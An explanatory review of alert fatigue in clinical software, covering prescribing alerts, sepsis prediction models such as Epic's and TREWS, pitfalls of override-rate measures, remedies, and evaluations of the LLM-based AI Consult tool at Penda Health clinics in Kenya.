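Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention or response to flags caused by receiving many of them. Much of the research concerns prescribing software, which checks each drug order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results and warns the doctor of any conflict. Similar software reminds clinicians about overdue vaccines and tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. They accepted about one reminder in five and fewer than one drug alert in 100. Many researchers attribute such low acceptance rates to fatigue, but the rates would be about as low if most of the alerts did not deserve a response.

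### Measures and their denominators

Suppose software monitors 20 patients on a hospital ward for a condition during one shift. It raises 40 alerts on 8 of them, but only one patient has the condition, and only two of the alerts concern that patient. The staff act on four alerts, including one of those two, and dismiss the other 36.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per case | 40 alerts ÷ 20 patients | 2 |
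| Alerts per shift | 40 alerts ÷ 1 shift | 40 |
| Positive predictive value, per alert | 2 right alerts ÷ 40 alerts | 5% |
| Positive predictive value, per patient | 1 patient with the condition ÷ 8 flagged patients | 12.5% |
| Cases checked per target found | 8 flagged patients ÷ 1 patient found | 8 |
| Override rate | 36 dismissed ÷ 40 alerts | 90% |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | 35 wrong alerts dismissed ÷ 36 dismissed | 97% |

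Positive predictive value per patient suits a decision that staff make once per stay, such as putting someone on a watch list, while the value per alert shows how often an interruption is worthwhile. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software's positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

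Response time should also be measured against all alerts, as the share answered within a fixed time. An average leaves out alerts that nobody answers, so it can make a department look fast when it ignores most of its alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports these shares for TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins. Clinicians recorded an evaluation within one hour for 53% of alerts, within three hours for 73%, and eventually for 89%.

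### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

The override rate depends on the accuracy of the alerts as well as on the reviewer:

override rate = 1 − [PPV × a₁ + (1 − PPV) × a₀]

PPV is the positive predictive value per alert, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of correct and wrong alerts that the reviewer accepts. Suppose a doctor accepts 80% of correct alerts and 5% of wrong ones. With the same attentiveness in each case, she overrides 57.5% of alerts when half are correct, 87.5% when 10% are correct, and 91% when 5% are correct.

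Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, apart from warnings of serious overdoses. Differences in the alerts' accuracy could account for much of that range. Van der Sijs also mentions a proposal by Bates and colleagues to cap override rates at 40%, a figure they did not explain. In the example, 73% of the alerts would have to be right for the doctor to meet that cap. A low override rate is not necessarily good, because reviewers may be deferring to wrong flags.

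Expert judgements of whether overrides were appropriate add information but can mislead. In the ward example, 97% of overrides were appropriate, even though staff dismissed half of the correct alerts. When few alerts are correct, the share of appropriate overrides will be high almost regardless of which alerts people dismiss. The share of correct alerts that people dismiss is a more useful measure. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, doctors overrode 68% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, including 48% of the correct ones.

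Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 later and earlier studies, with override rates from 46% to 96%. One of them, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert in outpatient care. Multiplying its override rates by the share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate gives a rough estimate of how many alerts clinicians wrongly dismissed:

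| Subject of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two kinds of alert alike.

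The experts' judgements are uncertain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years, 2009 to 2011. Clinicians again overrode 60% of them, but experts judged 68% of the sampled overrides appropriate instead of 12%. The sample came entirely from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who might be expected to do worse. The experts' criteria or the particular drug pairs probably explain much of the difference. Poly and colleagues report excellent agreement between raters within studies, but raters who share criteria can agree even if the criteria are too lenient.

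Reviewers may be lenient partly because they accept the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, and reviewers often accept it. Van der Sijs examined alerts about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, for which the sensible precaution is an electrocardiogram (ECG). After doctors overrode such an alert, only 33% of patients had an ECG within a month. Among patients with ECGs from before and after the override, 31% showed a clinically important change. The doctors had not necessarily promised an ECG, but the low rate of testing is a reason for evaluators to check whether monitoring took place.

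Counting actual harm is more direct. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients had adverse drug events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also judged whether those events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. A rate of 0.8% is one preventable event for every 125 overrides, which is serious across thousands of alerts, but a doctor would have to recognise the one dangerous override among 124 that cause no preventable harm.

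### Three explanations for a falling response

Ancker and colleagues distinguish cognitive overload from desensitization. Overload includes two problems. People may receive more alerts than they have time to assess, which a hospital would address by sending fewer. Or they may learn that few alerts are right and stop taking them seriously, which a hospital would address by making alerts more accurate. Desensitization means that people stop noticing an alert because they have seen it many times. A hospital would address this by changing or retiring the alerts that people see most often.

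The second explanation can describe sensible behaviour. Some staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them. But people may also adjust badly. Ancker and colleagues suggest that response rates may reflect probability matching, in which people respond about as often as a response proves useful. If 10% of alerts are right and a nurse who cannot tell which responds to 10% at random, she catches only 10% of the true cases. She would do better to respond to every alert if a miss is more than nine times as bad as checking a false alert, and to none if it is less than nine times as bad.

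Routine hospital records rarely show whether alert fatigue comes from the number of alerts, the share that are wrong, or repetition, because a lower threshold produces more alerts, a smaller share of correct ones, and often more repeats. An experiment can vary these one at a time. One group of reviewers could receive 10 alerts an hour and a second group 40, with 20% correct in both. A third group could receive 40 an hour with 60% correct, and a fourth could receive 40 an hour with 20% correct, where half of all the alerts are repeats.

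To find the cause of alert fatigue, researchers would need to record responses to correct and incorrect alerts separately. A reviewer with too little time should become worse at telling the two apart, so the acceptance rates for the two kinds should converge. A reviewer who has learned that few alerts are correct should accept fewer of both kinds but distinguish them as well as before. If repetition is the cause, the decline in responses should be mostly limited to the repeated alert, and responses should recover when a new alert appears.

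In a hospital, researchers can follow the same clinicians through busy and quiet days. This is better than comparing clinicians with each other, since those who receive more alerts may also have sicker patients. To test whether repetition makes staff respond less, researchers can compare staff who have seen an alert for months with colleagues who have just started. If the newcomers also respond less than people did when the alert was introduced, repetition is an unlikely explanation, and the alert itself may have become less useful.

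### Evidence on volume, accuracy and repetition

The study by Ancker and colleagues covered almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Acceptance did not measurably vary with a clinician's number of patients or visits, so the result does not simply reflect busy clinicians ignoring reminders.

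Although the acceptance rate falls as reminders increase, the number accepted per visit may barely change. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when each visit brings three, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the estimate implies that she accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit. Limited time for extra tasks could therefore explain the finding, even if clinicians pay no less attention to each reminder. To distinguish limited time from reduced attention, researchers would have to check whether clinicians still chose the most important reminders.

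The result for repeats may also partly reflect reverse causation. If a reminder comes back until somebody acts on it, clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more repeats. The study compared clinicians with one another. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts to see which were right.

The researchers found little sign of desensitization. Of the six new reminders they tracked, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and later in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, though, and new alerts may never have seemed novel to clinicians who already received thousands. Ancker and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit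 patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Other research gives some support to both volume and accuracy as causes. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which the odds of recalling a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. That would reduce a recall rate of 80%, for example, to about 70%. However, remembering a message is a different task from judging a flag. Ancker and colleagues also say it is well established in human performance research that false alarms make people respond less to alarms, and that false alarms may worsen performance on the task they interrupt.

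Comparisons between hospitals are much less informative, because the hospitals used different software and treated different patients. In the studies that van der Sijs reviewed, doctors at one site overrode 55% of alerts when they received 30 per 100 orders, while doctors at another overrode 94% when they received 14 per 100. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors overrode 92% when they received fewer than 8 per 100. These figures do not show that a high alert volume is harmless.

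### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within days and early treatment helps, so hospitals have a reason to accept many false alerts. In 2018 Epic, which makes electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63, much lower than the developer's figure. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%. These figures imply that the model flagged about 19% of stays while missing two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

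An increase in very sick patients can also overwhelm staff with alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, within about a month of its first hospitalised COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That is close to the 12% of alerts that were correct in the earlier study, but the two figures probably come from different settings and do not show whether staff acknowledged the correct alerts.

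TREWS had better results. In response to clinicians' feedback, its developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Across five hospitals and 469,419 patient encounters, it raised 31,591 alerts, about 7 per 100 encounters. Its sensitivity was 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* contrasts this with older alert criteria at other hospitals, under which fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 38% may be somewhat too high because it depends partly on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert.

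Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies it as a cohort study. Nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have responded faster when sepsis was obvious and easy to treat, and more slowly when a patient had several serious problems. The comparison also cannot show how patients would have fared without alerts.

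A randomised trial in Thailand avoids that problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that the alerts sped up treatment, but it does not show how many lives they saved or whether more patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

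Epic released a revised model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases in advance. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and they counted every score above the threshold as something staff might have to check.

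| Health system | Positive predictive value per encounter | High scores per case of sepsis within 4 hours | High scores per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 69 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 60 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 24 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 43 | 21 |

The revised model was clearly better than the original, whose positive predictive value per encounter was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But the threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, where sensitivity was about 42% if they are counted as missed.

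In emergency triage, staff decide which patients need attention first, so a false alert can take a bed or a doctor from someone else. *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 27 studies. The review estimated that for every 10,000 visits, AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and cause 45 to 120 additional false escalations. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, that is three or four false escalations for each extra case caught. This is far fewer than the number of high scores per sepsis case, but rushing a patient to a resuscitation bay takes far more resources than dismissing a message. The estimates come from modelling, and the underlying studies varied greatly and often did not test the AI on outside patients.

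### Measuring whether a remedy works

If a hospital does nothing about excessive alerts, staff may turn them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and in some of them staff had disabled or avoided the alarms. A planned remedy should reduce the burden on staff and miss fewer true cases than turning the alerts off would.

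A lower override rate is weak evidence that a remedy has worked. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where the rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists originally accepted 7 of 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden, they would still accept 7 and override the other 43, which is 86% of the remaining 50. They might save time, but they would respond no better to the alerts that remained. To detect an improvement in attention, researchers need to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

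**Higher thresholds and narrower rules** reduce volume directly, but their value depends on which alerts disappear. In 2007 the Dutch national drug database restricted its heart-rhythm warnings to the drugs most clearly linked to the problem. Van der Sijs applied the old and new rules to 49 patients who had ECGs before and after a doctor overrode one of these alerts:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
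| Alerts | 49 | 23 |
| Patients at risk who received an alert | 15 | 7 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 30% |

The new rules removed 53% of the alerts but also missed 53% of the patients at risk, about the same as discarding alerts at random. Reporting only the reduction in alerts would have made the change look like a success. The rules considered only the drugs, while the risk also depends on age, sex, heart disease and kidney function. The sample is small, and the calculation assumes that the old rules caught every patient at risk.

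TREWS suggests that waiting for more evidence can work better, because a sign of organ dysfunction is information about the patient. But waiting also delays the warning, so sepsis researchers should report how many hours of notice remain, as well as how many alerts are eliminated and how many cases are missed.

**Switching off the alerts that people override most often** is another way to cut volume. Van der Sijs asked 24 hospital pharmacists and doctors about 24 drug interaction alerts that made up a large share of overrides at a Rotterdam hospital. The group did not unanimously agree to switch off any of the alerts. More people wanted to switch off the ones that doctors overrode most, but their choices did not follow national ratings of how serious the interactions were. A hospital that relied on staff preferences might therefore remove frequent alerts rather than harmless ones.

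**Severity tiers** keep every alert but make the important ones stand out. Results have been mixed. In one hospital that van der Sijs reviewed, doctors overrode 27% of high-level and 53% of low-level overdose alerts, but 85% of high-level and 93% of low-level drug interaction alerts. In a primary-care study, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 85% of low-level ones, so the tiers made little difference. Tiers save time only if the minor alerts stop interrupting people, for example by appearing in a sidebar. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the evidence that tiers are feasible comes from single-site studies.

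Some hospitals also make serious alerts harder to dismiss. At one, doctors overrode 65.3% of warnings even though they had to telephone a pharmacist for a password first, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. They are very unlikely to have overridden those warnings without noticing them. The extra step may prevent careless overrides, but it takes two people's time and would be impractical for frequent, inaccurate alerts.

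The trade-off is clearer for **suppressing repeats**. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, about 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians accepted about 12% of its later appearances, compared with 0.1% for drug alerts. Silencing a drug alert after one override would therefore have changed almost no decisions, but silencing reminders this way would have lost some useful prompts. Because a patient's condition can change, a safer rule would show the drug alert again after a new test result or a higher dose.

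In 2026, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first. The number of alerts fell substantially at all four health systems, but the positive predictive value remained low. The rule can also block a needed alert, for example when a nurse correctly dismisses the first one and the patient deteriorates two hours later. Researchers could measure this risk by counting the patients who developed sepsis during a silent period.

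**Daily limits** cap the number of alerts staff must review, however many patients are ill. Suppose a ward allows 10 alerts per shift. Without the limit, the software would raise 15 alerts on a normal shift, 2 of them correct, and 40 on a bad shift, 6 of them correct. If the software's scores ranked alerts no better than chance, the limit would keep, on average, two-thirds of the correct alerts on the normal shift but only a quarter on the bad one. Good ranking would reduce the loss, but the limit would still be most dangerous when the most patients needed help, as in the spring of 2020. A hospital could instead treat the tenth alert as a signal to bring in another nurse.

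## Language models that flag errors during medical visits

Most prescribing alerts compare a drug order with fixed rules. A large language model can read everything a clinician has typed, so it can also flag a missing question or test, or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. This wider scope gives it more chances both to prevent errors and to interrupt clinicians unnecessarily.

Two large studies have tested such a tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Each case is one visit, and the target is an error in the clinician's notes or plan. The reviewer is the same clinician, so reviewing a flag means reconsidering their own work.

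### When AI Consult interrupts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems that AI Consult replaced. From 2019, decision trees reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other work to improve quality, but the trees covered few of the problems patients brought. In February 2024, Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

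The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to follow the suggestion. In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. After a red alert about this, the clinician removed the drug.

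Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A check that runs too early flags problems in unfinished notes. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of whatever the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Speed also mattered, because an alert is of little use after the decision. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework it to bring the average response time below three seconds.

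Penda sets the alert thresholds in the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each set of notes. The prompt defines each colour and gives examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Many of those alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have required much fuller notes than the clinics were used to, so Penda relaxed the rule.

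This makes the tool harder to evaluate than software that gives each flag a score. Without scores, evaluators cannot trace a FROC curve by varying a threshold. The colours provide only two operating points, red alone or red and yellow together. Rewording the prompt to remove one kind of alert may also change others, so evaluators need to test each new version.

### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on alerts by counting visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. If a clinician responds to a red alert by changing the notes or the plan, the software checks again and may return yellow or green.

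By itself, the rate says little about the alerts, since clinicians also correct some problems unprompted as they go on writing. Penda therefore ran AI Consult in shadow mode for a comparison group, logging the colours without showing them. Korom and colleagues report approximate rates for both groups:

| Share of visits | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First check red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
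| First check red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Last check red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Last check red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

By the end of the study, showing clinicians the alerts had roughly halved the share of visits that ended in red. If most visits that ended in red had also started in red, clinicians who saw the alerts cleared about 43% of the initial reds, compared with 11% to 20% for those who did not. Without a comparison group whose alerts were hidden, an evaluator might have credited the tool with the full 43%.

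A visit can stay red because the clinician never saw the alert, saw it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. These causes call for different remedies, and a clinician who disagreed may have been right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who, according to the notes, were vomiting everything they swallowed. In the first month, the two groups' rates were almost the same. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and began coaching clinicians to respond to them.

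A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because a clinician can clear an alert by giving a different drug or by typing a sentence that justifies the original one. Penda also showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to clear alerts whether or not the advice was sound. An evaluator could count how many visits in a sample that went from red to green involved a change in the patient's care.

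Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in first red alerts, from 45% to 35%, as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Shadow mode makes some other explanations unlikely, since a change in the prompt or in seasonal illnesses would have affected both groups. But clinicians may have learned to write notes that trigger fewer alerts rather than to treat patients better. Hiding the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks, and having physicians examine the same patients, would help distinguish between these explanations.

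### The 2025 study

The figures come from a study that Penda ran with OpenAI, which paid for it and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. According to its abstract, the study covers 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025, although the two groups add up to 39,579. The main analysis starts on March 1, when Penda began its coaching.

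A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are approximate, worked out from the published reductions:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
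|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Adjusting for the clinic, the patient and differences between clinicians barely changed the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors. In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. The coaching is a likely reason for the improvement, but by then the clinicians also had more practice and Penda had made the tool faster.

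These error rates depend heavily on the raters' judgement. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller. A shared preference for detailed notes would make it look larger, because AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

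Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' ratings did. This may be partly because OpenAI models apply similar standards, and the clinicians with the tool had spent weeks revising their notes in response to feedback from another OpenAI model.

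The physicians' ratings also provide a test of the flags themselves. For each category, Korom and colleagues compared the last colour of the visit with the panel's verdict, using the hidden colours for the comparison group:

| Type of error | Error rate if last check was red | If yellow | If green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
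| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but the study found no evidence that they were informative about investigations. A green check was also far from a guarantee that there were no errors. The widths of the published confidence intervals suggest that only about one in six diagnostic errors was in a visit left in red for diagnosis, while more than a quarter were in visits left in green. Clinicians had already corrected some of the flagged errors, so these shares don't measure the tool's sensitivity, but they show how much remained after its last check.

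Patients fared about the same in both groups. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better (P = 0.23). Callers reached fewer than 40% of patients, and how people feel is an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who received a drug the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

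The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and its reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. The reviewers judged that two patients' deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. One patient was an infant in the AI group, seen early in the rollout when red alerts did not always appear. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, whose red alerts were hidden. A hospital that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch the hidden alerts for emergencies.

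### The randomised trial

A trial at the same company followed almost immediately, from April 22 to July 16, 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

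The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers called patients after 3 and 14 days, and family physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly in the control group's favour. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, it was 0.77, in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

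An adjustment can reverse the order when the groups contain different mixes of clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

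The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 2% and 13%. Such gaps are more likely when researchers randomise about a hundred clinicians than when they randomise each patient's exam, as in MASAI.

Adjusting for the clinician works differently because each clinician was in only one group, so their own results can't be compared across groups. In the raw totals, a clinician with 300 patients counts ten times as much as one with 30. The statistical model attributes part of each clinician's failure rate to that clinician personally, which limits the influence of a few busy clinicians with unusually good or bad results.

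The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on the statistical model and doesn't establish a benefit, since the confidence interval includes 1. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent confirmations.

The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no clear improvement when they counted specific actions:

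| Action | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 42% | 46% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children assessed for it | 38% | 36% |

All three differences could be due to chance. The antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but that analysis was not part of the original plan.

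### What a sample of red alerts leaves out

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%) and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Most studies of drug alerts have found much higher rates of outright rejection.

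The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts completely, so in at least 484 of the 716 cases they had followed some or all of the advice. A measure that counted partial compliance as success would have missed most of the unjustified responses.

The 91.8% measures the quality of the advice in red alerts, but not what the system missed. If a clinician overlooked pneumonia and the check came back green, the visit could not be in this sample. A system that raised a red alert only for the most obvious errors could score close to 100% while missing almost everything else. To estimate sensitivity, the panel would also have had to review a random sample of green and yellow visits.

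The 91.8% is also not quite a positive predictive value, because advice to ask another question can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician's plan was already right. To calculate one, reviewers would have to decide separately whether each visit contained an error, preferably before seeing the alert.

### Three ways of judging the same plans

At Penda, most judgements of quality came from people reading notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports ratings from physicians who had examined the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both versions of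 the worker's plan without being told which was which. Neither the worker nor the model influenced the patient's care.

This is a sequential reader study with an unusually good reference standard. The physician could notice symptoms that the worker had not recorded, which someone reading only the notes could not do. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and three academic physicians later reviewed the notes of 59 patients.

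The health workers were enthusiastic. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Other judges disagreed about the revised plans:

| Measure | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, on-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −1 point, could be chance |
| Plans with an error, on-site physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | −4 points, could be chance |
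| Plans with an error, later reviewers, the same 59 patients | 63% | −16 points |
| Malaria tests on patients without malaria | 52% of patients | −4 points |
| Urinary tests on patients without an infection | 7% of patients | +4 points |
| Anaemia tests on patients without anaemia | 8% of patients | +5 points |

The on-site physicians saw some small improvements. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell from about 38% to 36%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

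The laboratory results show why more testing did not help. Feedback led workers to request 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which came back positive. Workers would have tested four of the 49 patients with confirmed anaemia under their original plans and five under their revised plans. The on-site physicians would also have tested only four, so their decisions are an imperfect standard.

The sharpest disagreement was over the 59 patients whom both groups of physicians assessed. The groups agreed barely more often than chance on whether a plan could cause short-term harm (kappa 0.03 to 0.06). Abaluck and colleagues selected these patients because the on-site physicians had given the original plan a high harm rating or had rated the two versions very differently, so the 16-point improvement cannot be generalized to all 660 patients. However, the selection cannot explain why the two groups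 judged the same plans so differently.

A manual check suggested that much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led workers to address it, and the later reviewers gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs. Only long follow-up could show whether the extra treatment helped.

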